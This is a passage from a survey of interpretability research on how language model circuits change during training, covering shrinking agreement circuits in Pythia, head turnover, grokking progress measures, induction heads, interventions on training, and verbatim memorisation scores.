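Most of the decline comes early, and it is not steady. In Pythia-1b, the count falls to 21 at step 18,000, rises to 41 at step 50,000 and ends at 31. Of the 21 neurons, 20 are also among the 41. Small changes may mean little because the counts are interpolated between powers of two, but the overall decline is much too large to be an artefact of interpolation. Across the ten 410m runs, the median count falls from about 470 at step 2,000 to about 22 at the end.

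Yao and colleagues also ran a separate check on Pythia-1b that avoids the interpolation. They measured what share of the 1,024 top-ranked neurons' joint contribution, beyond that of the heads alone, came from the best 16. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, that share rose from 12% to 52% for necessity and from 18% to 65% for sufficiency.

The result depends on where neurons are counted and on the threshold. At a threshold of 70%, Pythia-1b's count rises again at the last checkpoint, probably because the finished model relies more on neurons at the point of prediction, which this count leaves out.

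Seeds 3 and 4 are the two outlier runs with spikes in training loss. In both, the neuron count rebounds at the spike. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to do agreement around step 123,000. It relearned the task, but training ended before the circuit had shrunk again. Only one of the 35 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000 was among the 255 in it at the end.

In seed 3, training loss spiked at around step 83,000 without reducing agreement at all, yet none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the final 30. This is the study's clearest case of neurons being replaced while the score stayed the same. The spike was still a behavioural warning, because training loss is calculated from the model's outputs.

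### One head takes over from another

The attention heads changed too. For each Pythia-1b head listed, the table below gives the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores. L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
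| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

A researcher who studied the model at step 5,000 would have correctly identified L15H7 as the main head carrying number. Anyone who used that finding to edit the finished model would have been editing a head that by then contributed almost nothing.

To see whether the neurons changed along with the heads, Yao and colleagues used a form of path patching. They measured a neuron's effect on the choice of verb, then repeated the test with one head's input from that neuron's position held at its original value. Whatever part of the effect disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through L15H7. Later, many worked through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. Many of the neurons therefore kept their role, but a different head passed on their information.

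In four of the ten 410m runs, the leading head at step 2,000 was still leading at the end. In the other six, a different head had replaced it. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, as in Pythia-1b, in a later layer in two, and in the same layer in one. The top three heads changed in every run. Yao and colleagues do not explain these changes. They suggest that the large early circuit forms by chance from whatever features help, and then acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, but they have not tested this.

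### What remains at the end

The final circuit in Pythia-1b consists of 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or words that aren't nouns. The head, L13H7, carries this information to the last position, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verbs. Three push towards the right verb. The other five push against it, and ablating them together widens the agreement gap by about 25%.

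The circuit's 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency are close to the most that neurons in its layers and positions can achieve. Using all of them, about 6,000 times as many, gives 83% and 88%. The circuit also works on sentences it was not built from, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. However, an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cuts sufficiency to 42%, possibly because the last eight neurons work only directly after a noun phrase.

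The circuit also covers only one route through the model. It leaves out L15H2, some neurons at the preposition, and the MLP in layer 0, which may be where the model first computes whether the noun is plural. Ablating that MLP damages predictions so severely that Yao and colleagues could not include it in the comparison.

### The same steps carried out by different parts

Tigges and colleagues studied the same family of models and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They followed four tasks across 300 billion tokens of training and emphasised how much stays the same. On each task, nearly all the models ended at about the same level, and their scores rarely fell after they had learned it. The only marked decline was in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, on agreement.

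Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model also has successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and help with the Greater-Than task. Its main successor head lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks held steady throughout.

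To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished Pythia-160m does the John-and-Mary task. Its method resembles the one in GPT-2 small, but its S-inhibition heads get their information from induction heads rather than duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, also help by acting on the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small heads of this kind worked against the right answer.

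They then measured the importance of each step at earlier checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the measures stayed stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. There were small differences between model sizes; for example, the larger models do use duplicate-token heads.

The two studies are consistent if we distinguish the steps a model carries out from the heads that perform them. At both step 2,000 and step 143,000, Pythia-1b handles subject-verb agreement by registering the subject's number, carrying it to the end of the input and choosing a verb. But a description that names the head carrying the number is out of date by step 18,000. Similarly, a name mover copies the remaining name throughout training in Pythia-160m, but that name mover is not always head 6 in layer 4.

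The individual steps of the computation may also change. At training step 2,000, L15H7 took its information about grammatical number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13H7 took a substantial part of this information from the preposition, so the information must have reached the preposition first.

The evidence that algorithms persist also has limits. Tigges and colleagues checked the steps over training for only one of their four tasks. They built their measures from the finished circuit, so the measures are good at showing that its steps were already important earlier, but worse at finding a step that the model used early and then dropped. They also warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, might show a different pattern.

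Parts of a model sometimes keep their roles as training continues. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a model with 124 million parameters whose training text switched partway from one collection of web pages to another. All five of its induction heads kept their role, with no decline. The two collections were similar, so this was a fairly mild test. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership was generally more stable in larger models, although the circuit for the pronoun task changed considerably even late in training.

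Differences between runs suggest why one head can replace another without much effect on the score. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested whether the smallest Pythia models, with 14 million parameters, use a neighbouring word to work out the meaning of an ambiguous one. The learning curves were very similar across seeds, but the head that attended most to the helpful word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. If a head's location depends partly on the random starting point, several heads can presumably do the same job, and further training can shift the work between them.

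### Grokking: progress before test accuracy moves

The best-known early demonstration of hidden change concerns grokking, in which a network first gets its training examples right and only much later, often suddenly, gets new examples right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon reached 100% accuracy on those. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

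The finished network places the numbers around circles, as in the Clock algorithm. Each circle has a frequency, the number of times one goes round it while counting from 0 to 112. Of 56 possible frequencies, the network relied on five. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could calculate two new losses at every earlier stage:

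- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the five key frequencies. It shows how good the general method is by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the five key frequencies. It shows how well the network manages without the general method.

These losses divide training into three phases. In the first, the network memorises its training pairs. In the second, restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises, so the network is starting to depend on the general method even for sums it has memorised, though test accuracy is still low. In the third, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, removes the memorising parts, and test accuracy finally jumps.

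A network can contain a working method and still give wrong answers. Suppose that, on an unseen sum, the general method adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, while the memorising parts, which training never fitted to that sum, happen to add 6 to the logit of a wrong one. The network gets the sum wrong. If weight decay cuts the 6 to 5, the answer is still wrong and accuracy does not change. Once the memorising parts add less than 4, the network gets the sum right. Gradual change in the two parts therefore produces a sudden change in accuracy.

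The evidence for the three phases is strong because Nanda and colleagues understood nearly the whole network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute whether networks like this one use the Clock algorithm, but their dispute doesn't affect the two losses, because calculating them requires only the key frequencies.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out a limitation of progress measures, which is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nobody could have calculated restricted loss during the run without already knowing which five frequencies the network would settle on. The survey also describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. They predicted that a network could also lose its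 ability to generalise if it continued training on too little data, and experiments confirmed this.

The shrinking agreement circuit only partly resembles grokking, to which Yao and colleagues compare it. The addition network's early solution failed on new examples, but Pythia-1b already chose the right verbs in 99% of the test pairs at step 2,000, when its circuit was largest, so there is little sign that it had merely memorised sentences.

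### Neurons that detect German

Parts of a model can also form early and come into use only later. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia-70m for context neurons, which respond to a general property of the text, in this case that it is in German. They tested how well each neuron's value alone distinguished German sentences from English ones in text from the European Parliament. They found 229 neurons that did this accurately at some point in training. Most became accurate around checkpoint 10, early in training, and had lost the ability by checkpoint 15.

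Ablating most of these neurons did not noticeably change the model's predictions. A neuron can therefore distinguish the two languages well without noticeably affecting the output, which is also the standard objection to probes.

One neuron, number 669 in layer 3, was an exception and kept improving until checkpoint 30. The rest of the model gradually came to rely on it. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Part of this effect was direct, because the neuron raises the scores of common German tokens. The rest went through neurons in later layers that complete common German trigrams (three-token sequences).

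The model learned to predict these trigrams around checkpoint 10, and its loss on them hardly improved afterwards. Ablating neuron 669 had almost no effect on those predictions at first, but by the end it more than doubled the loss. The model had connected two abilities it already had, detecting German and completing trigrams, into what Quirke and colleagues call a second-order circuit. They do not know why the connection formed, since it did not reduce the loss, but they suspect that it stops the trigram neurons from responding by mistake to text in other languages. A test containing only German trigrams would not show that benefit.

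Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams because the finished model depended on neuron 669 to predict them, so a large effect at the end was guaranteed. Other German trigrams may depend on the neuron much less. But the selection does not explain why the dependence grew so slowly when the model had predicted these trigrams well since checkpoint 10. The effect also grew on ordinary German text, where the result does not depend on a choice of trigrams.

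### Facts in a larger model

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, looked for similar changes in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They tested 40 checkpoints on 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". The model first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after 104 billion training tokens, and on facts about people's names, such as a film's director, after 293 billion.

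In one study, researchers traced a model's predictions back through the network at each checkpoint and kept only the parts whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then sorted these parts by how widely the model used them. A general attention head contributes across whole sentences, while an answer-specific head contributes only to the answers of particular facts. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 over training. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, while an answer-specific head had only a 48% chance. Another 29% of answer-specific heads became inactive, and most of the rest began to contribute to a whole type of fact.

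Some of this turnover may come from the method. A head whose contribution hovers around the threshold will appear to switch on and off. A head that starts to help with more facts also leaves the answer-specific group, even if it still does what it did before. Hakimi and colleagues stress that the answer-specific heads in the final model overlapped by only 0.2 with those in the checkpoint just before it. But more than two-thirds of the training run separates the two checkpoints, which come after 838 billion and about 2.7 trillion tokens.

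The tracing method also estimates contributions without intervening on the model, because activation patching at 40 checkpoints of this size would have taken too much compute. The study is therefore weaker evidence about causes than the work on agreement.

The MLPs looked much more stable than the heads. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be partly because they treated each layer's MLP, which contains thousands of neurons, as a single unit. The agreement results support that warning, because a study that treated each MLP in Pythia-1b as a single unit could easily have missed the fall from 555 important neurons to 31.

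### What the scores alone would have suggested

From the agreement scores alone, the Pythia models would seem to have finished learning agreement within the first 2% of training and then become slightly worse at it. Little about agreement would seem to have changed in the second half of the seed 3 run. On the John-and-Mary task, the model kept roughly the same steps but changed which heads carried them out, though the curves alone would suggest that its method had not changed.

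Judging by test accuracy alone, one would think that the addition network made no progress for thousands of passes and then suddenly learned to add. The loss on German trigrams would suggest that the model had nothing more to learn about them after checkpoint 10. The scores on facts about places would suggest that OLMo-7B's mechanism for recalling them was largely in place by about 100 billion tokens, but hundreds of heads had yet to come into use.

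## What lies behind a sudden rise or fall in a score?

When a score rises or falls sharply, several things usually change inside the model at about the same time. Researchers need experiments to find out which of these changes moved the score, and some kinds of experiment provide much stronger evidence than others.

### Worse than guessing

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a fall in Pythia models' scores on the John-and-Mary task early in training. They scored only the choice between the two names, so guessing gets 50%. Pythia-160m starts near that level, drops to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later gets nearly every sentence right. At the lowest point, which they call the floor, the mean logit difference is −0.753, or odds of about two to one in favour of "John", the name that occurs twice. Both names are still unlikely continuations at that point, with a mean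 probability of 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one.

The model's general predictions improved throughout this period. Its loss on a fixed sample of text from the training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000 without ever rising, so a reader could not tell from the loss curve that anything was getting worse.

The fall also appears in other runs and with other sentences. All nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested at this size went below chance, and their lowest scores averaged 27.7%. With new names and sentence templates, the original model's lowest score was 34.2%. The lowest of many noisy scores can be low by luck, so they also checked that the score was lowest at the same checkpoint for two different sets of names.

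A score well below chance points to a consistent preference for the wrong answer, as in the copies of BERT that scored 0% on HANS. Some part of the model may be pushing it towards "John", or it may lack a part that should push it away.

### One piece of information with opposite effects

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for where the error arises in the sentence. They overwrote the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the values from a sentence that has "Alice" in that position. When the score was at its floor, this raised the logit difference by 0.953, enough to make the model prefer the right name on average. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.123, from +3.790 to −0.333.

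The values from the other sentence might themselves have influenced the results, so Dahiya and Blondin repeated the test with random numbers scaled to the same overall size. The results hardly changed, which means the effect comes from destroying the information at that word. They then tried random replacement at other positions.

| Position replaced | Change at the floor | Change at the end of training |
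|---|---|---|
| Second "John", values from the "Alice" sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random values | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random values | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random values | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John", random values | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect changes sign only at the second "John". Without the information at that position, the early and mature models both have little preference, at +0.200 and −0.333 respectively. With that information, the early model favours "John" and the mature model avoids it.

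A behavioural study could have found part of this. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the second "John" in the text to another name, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's logit difference rose by 0.456 at the point in training where it had been lowest, and fell by 4.076 at the end. The outputs alone therefore show that repeating the name lowers the logit difference early in training and raises it later.

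### Copying heads and a missing suppressor

To find heads that push towards the wrong name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head in turn and kept those whose replacement shifted the model towards the right name. They kept 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160m. They then fixed this set and measured the combined effect of replacing the heads on prompts with other names and templates. On the original prompts, some improvement was guaranteed because they had chosen heads whose replacement improved the score there.

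Each head's output was replaced with its average over sentences without a repeated name, so that the replacement carried no information about a particular name. The logit difference rose by 0.804 at 160 million parameters, 0.285 at 410 million and 0.381 at 1 billion. A stricter score, which also required the right name to gain on a third name not in the sentence, rose at all three sizes too, but its uncertainty interval at 1 billion parameters included zero.

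Heads can do harm without copying anything, so Dahiya and Blondin tested for copying separately. They left the sentence unchanged but gave the heads the values they would have read if the first "John" had been the other name. The heads' contribution shifted from "John" towards that other name, so the heads pass on whichever name they read at that position.

Dahiya and Blondin found the missing part by working backwards from the end of training. In the mature 160M model, head 9 in layer 8 does most to favour the right name. Replacing its output lowers the logit difference by 2.66, but accuracy stays at 78%, so other parts also help. From the last position, this head directs 93% of its attention to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. When the score is lowest, the head directs less than 1% of its attention there and has almost no effect on the logit. A thousand steps later, as the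 score recovers, it directs 85% of its attention there.

To test whether this head's late development matters, they copied its mature parameters into the floor checkpoint and changed nothing else. They did the same with the corresponding heads in the two larger models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| After the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
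| Share of the gap to the mature model closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 69% | 89% | 81% |

The transplant raised the logit difference more than replacing the copying heads did, at every size. This fits a simple picture in which the score equals suppression minus copying. Removing the copying can raise the score to zero at most, while adding suppression can make it positive. The result also implies that the rest of the early model already supplies what the mature head needs to find the second "John".

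### What the account leaves open

The biggest open question is why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has a pathway that puts the repeated name forward, since before that there is nothing to suppress. The order may instead come from the training text. These explanations are hard to separate using existing checkpoints because copying comes first in every run where Dahiya and Blondin traced both. They say that separating them would require changing the data or the training itself.

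The transplant also leaves between a third and two-thirds of the gap unexplained. Replacing everything at the second "John" shows where the relevant information is, but not whether the model uses the fact that the name is repeated, the name itself or something else. The full account of copying and suppression covers only these three sizes of Pythia.

In two other models, both GPT-2 runs by a Stanford group, disrupting information about the repetition helped at step 1,500 and did harm at the end of training, and the heads that later did the suppressing had almost no effect at step 1,500. The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker. Early in training, its logit difference is −0.220, and replacing the values at the second mention raises it by only 0.045, too little to account for most of the model's wrong preference. At the end of training, the same replacement has the opposite effect, lowering the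 logit difference by 5.137.

A similar reversal occurs in the Greater-Than task. Replacing the values at the starting year helped at step 1,000 but hurt at the end of training. The 410M model already had 55% accuracy at step 1,000, so a part's effect can change sign without accuracy visibly dipping below chance.

### From coincidence to cause

The evidence that an internal change caused a change in score can take three forms, which make up a rough ladder:

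- **Same timing.** The two changes happen in the same stretch of training. They may still have a common cause, or no connection.
- **Intervention on a checkpoint.** The researcher ablates, patches or transplants a part at one moment of training. This shows what the model depends on at that moment.
- **Intervention on training.** The researcher blocks, forces or speeds up the internal change while the model is learning, and sees whether the score still changes. This tests whether the change mattered for learning.

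The growth of the suppressing head during the recovery is evidence from timing. The transplant intervenes on a checkpoint, and is a stronger test here than ablation because it adds something the early model lacked. Neither the timing nor the transplant shows what would have happened if the head had never developed. Another head might have taken over, as happened with agreement in Pythia-1b.

Research on sudden rises includes evidence of all three forms.

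### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. During the same period, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

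An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The earlier head has recorded at the position of "Dursley" that the previous word was "Mrs", and the induction head finds "Dursley" by matching that record to the current word.

This copying improves some predictions and worsens others. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". Average performance improves, but the score on a test made only of cases like "Mrs Potter" would suddenly fall.

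Pythia-160m reaches its floor on the John-and-Mary task at about 4.2 billion tokens, within the window that Olsson and colleagues found for induction heads. This shared timing is poor evidence that induction heads cause the fall on this task as well. The sentence ends in "gave a drink to", and the earlier "to" comes before "the store", so an induction head that follows the simple rule would promote "the", not "John". The copying heads may still turn out to overlap with the induction heads.

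Olsson and colleagues are careful about this distinction. They rate how strongly each of their arguments supports the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning. Three of their ratings are given below.

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
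| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |

The timing evidence covers dozens of models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common cause is harder to rule out. At this point in training, the model may learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that use context. Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes a coincidence in time less surprising.

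The change of architecture is an intervention on training. One-layer models never form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two layers, and they never have the jump either. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a way around this. A head decides where to attend by comparing its query with a "key" vector at each position, and they let the model blend each key with the previous one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

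The number $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the model learns it separately for each head. A position can now carry information about the previous word without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning jumped in one-layer models, and the jump came earlier in deeper models than it did without the change. This makes a causal link between induction heads and the jump more likely, but the change also makes other uses of adjacent words easier to learn, so it doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads.

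Ablation is more precise. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In models with MLPs, an MLP may process what a head copies, so it is harder to attribute the drop in in-context learning to the head alone. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, where the evidence consists of timing, similarity to the small models and a few striking examples, such as an induction head that also matches words across English, French and German.

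They also warn that the mechanism could change after the window while the score stays level. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) supports this warning with ten checkpoints each from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. About two-thirds of the final induction heads passed Xu's test for that role within the first 2% of training. But many of the early heads later lost the role and others gained it, so the circuits at formation and at the end of training had a Jaccard overlap of only about a third.

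Xu ablated heads that had stopped looking like induction heads and found that those that had become duplicate-token heads still supported copying, while those that now attended mainly to the first token of the text did not.

Xu's data also include a jump that may look sharp because the checkpoints are far apart. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in the study. Those checkpoints are almost 150 billion training tokens apart, about half the total used to train Pythia.

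### Blocking syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) altered BERT's training to test a claim about grammar. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads come to focus on the words grammatically linked to a given word, such as the verb that goes with an object. The researchers measured this syntactic attention by how accurately the attention weights alone identified the grammatical links in a sentence.

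The loss fell steeply in all three runs between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention climbed quickly at the start of this fall, and the BLiMP score began to rise sharply soon afterwards. The changes were still abrupt on continuous measures, so the scoring rule did not create them. But across runs with different seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not more capable, which is a reason to doubt that syntactic attention matters.

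Angelica Chen and colleagues therefore changed what the model was trained to do. They added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in missing words. $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three seeds.

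| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

The permanent penalty prevented both the spike in syntactic attention and the sharp rise in BLiMP. This is much better evidence that the first causes the second than the order of events in ordinary training. But it doesn't show that all of the model's grammar depends on syntactic attention, because the penalised models still gain 17 of the 24 points that ordinary training adds to the 50% expected from guessing. Angelica Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also raised the general loss, so some of the other seven points may be missing because the model is worse overall.

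The other two conditions were rewarding syntactic attention throughout training and penalising it only briefly. The reward left BLiMP scores unchanged and made the loss much worse, so more syntactic attention is not always better. The brief penalty gave a slightly better loss than ordinary training, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Angelica Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears as an early drop in loss, around step 6,000, when they suppress syntactic attention. Removing the penalty during that drop produced the worst models, and when they suppressed syntactic attention for longer, the spike in it never came.

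They also explain why ablating these heads in a finished model would not have answered their question. Ablation can overstate how much a head mattered to learning, because later parts of the network may have come to rely on its output. Removing the head then does damage, even though a model trained without it would have done fine. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because a head may be needed during training but do nothing by the end.

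### Three parts behind one jump

Test accuracy jumped in the grokking experiment because two gradual changes crossed, and parts that depend on each other can produce a jump in a different way. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a product. A version with three single numbers is enough to see it. Suppose a model must make $a \times b \times c$ equal 1, with the loss

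$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

Training moves $a$ at a rate of $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. Increasing any one of them barely reduces the loss while the other two are small, so the loss hardly moves for a long time. As all three grow, each speeds up the others, and the loss drops steeply. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, $a$'s initial rate is 0.9, about 90 times faster, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

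Singh and colleagues used this idea to analyze how an induction head forms. They trained small two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to tell which was correct. Then it rose quickly to 99.99%.

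Their method, clamping, fixes part of the computation in its correct final form from the first training step while the rest of the network learns normally. They applied it to a network with a single active head in the second layer.

| Clamped from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous item | much the same |
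| Everything in the first layer | a sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label | a short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching of images | a smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues use these curves to identify three parts that have to develop together: one in the first layer that passes on information about the previous item, one that matches the current image to an earlier image, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier work mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy to learn.

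The division also explains why using more image classes or more labels delayed the jump. The two delays look alike on the overall learning curve but had different causes. With the other parts clamped, extra classes slowed only the matching, and extra labels slowed only the copying.

The same study shows why it helps to intervene on training as well as on the finished network. Removing the strongest second-layer head from the finished network lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head in that layer barely affected it. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, as did the other heads together. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of these heads active, each of the eight could learn the task, but more slowly. Extra heads therefore speed up learning, though the finished network can reach nearly the same accuracy without most of them.

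Clamping requires the researcher to know the correct final form of every part in advance. That is feasible for a two-layer network on a task built for the purpose, but not for the grammar of BERT, where Angelica Chen and colleagues had to use a much less precise penalty. Researchers also judge partly by eye whether a curve is smooth enough to hide no further parts.

### The text that builds induction heads

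A third way to intervene on training is to change the text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Jianhui Chen and colleagues delayed the formation of induction heads by removing the sequences that most influenced it, and sped it up by duplicating them. These sequences were highly repetitive, and included XML and LaTeX markup, computer code, database rows and gibberish that repeats the same few letters. A developer who filtered out such text as rubbish might delay a mechanism that the model uses on ordinary prose.

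Influential sequences occurred evenly throughout the period studied, so the jump did not come from a burst of useful text. When the researchers swapped in influential sequences from earlier or later training, those also worked. Induction heads continued to develop even when training skipped 95% of the sequences in the critical window. In the retrained models, the heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers had removed or duplicated the influential text. The choice of text therefore affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

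This experiment also bears on Olsson and colleagues' claim. When Jianhui Chen and colleagues made the induction heads form earlier or later, the timing of in-context learning on Wikipedia text shifted in the same direction. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. It is better evidence than shared timing in a single ordinary run, because the two moved together when the researchers deliberately changed the training.

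But removing repetitive passages from the training text could weaken other mechanisms along with induction heads, because such passages reward any mechanism that uses earlier context. Jianhui Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible. Intervening on training therefore may not isolate a single cause. Ablating the induction heads in the retrained models would show how much of the change in in-context learning depends on them.

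They then had a language model describe the patterns in the influential text and write programs to generate more of it. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score, which measures how strongly the heads attend to the right earlier token. In models from 14 to 160 million parameters, the score was 10 to 16% higher than with ordinary training over the same period. Patterns found with the 14M model worked better in the 160M model than patterns found with the 160M model itself. General loss and recall of facts stayed about the same.

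Changing what a model is rewarded for copying could also help explain why copying comes before suppression in the John-and-Mary task. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) provides most of a suitable design. It trains a Pythia-style model but excludes from the loss every token that an induction head could predict from an earlier matching pair of tokens (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens). Repetitions of single words still count toward the loss. The wrong "John" is such a repetition, so an experiment on the dip would have to exclude those too. If suppression then failed to develop, that would support the idea that it develops only when there is copying to suppress. If it developed at the usual time, the order would have to have another cause, such as the training text. The study's main comparison uses one seed per condition, but an experiment on the timing of two mechanisms would need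 several.

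## What do memorisation curves leave unexplained?

An induction head copies text from earlier in the same passage. A language model can also reproduce text that it saw only in training, sometimes word for word. This verbatim memorisation worries developers because the text may be private or copyrighted. Anyone with the training data can easily track it across checkpoints by comparing the model's output with the original text.

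### Scoring a passage

The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and counts how much of the continuation it reproduces. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, use the first 32 tokens as the prompt and let the model generate 32 more, taking the most probable token each time. If $S$ is the training passage and $G$ is the same prompt followed by the model's own continuation, the memorisation score is

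$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}\big(S_{32+i} = G_{32+i}\big),$$

the share of positions at which the two texts have the same token. A passage counts as memorised only if the score is 1.

The paper illustrates the score with a shorter, invented example. The prompt is "The patient name is", and the true continuation is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." If the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom.", it matches seven of the ten tokens, counting the full stop, and scores 0.7. The score gives "the" as much weight as "Jane". It also compares texts position by position, so one extra word near the start can make every later token count as wrong.

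Although the test uses only outputs, running it on a whole training corpus takes a lot of computation. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same text, so passing the full corpus through seven checkpoints would take more than training the model did. Biderman and colleagues therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, which takes about 1% of the training computation per checkpoint.

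### Model size and forgetting

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) used a looser measure in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, counting a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess given the true text before it. Among models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia text, the larger ones needed fewer passes through the data to guess 90% of its tokens correctly. They also memorised more before they began to overfit, that is, before their predictions on held-out text started to get worse.

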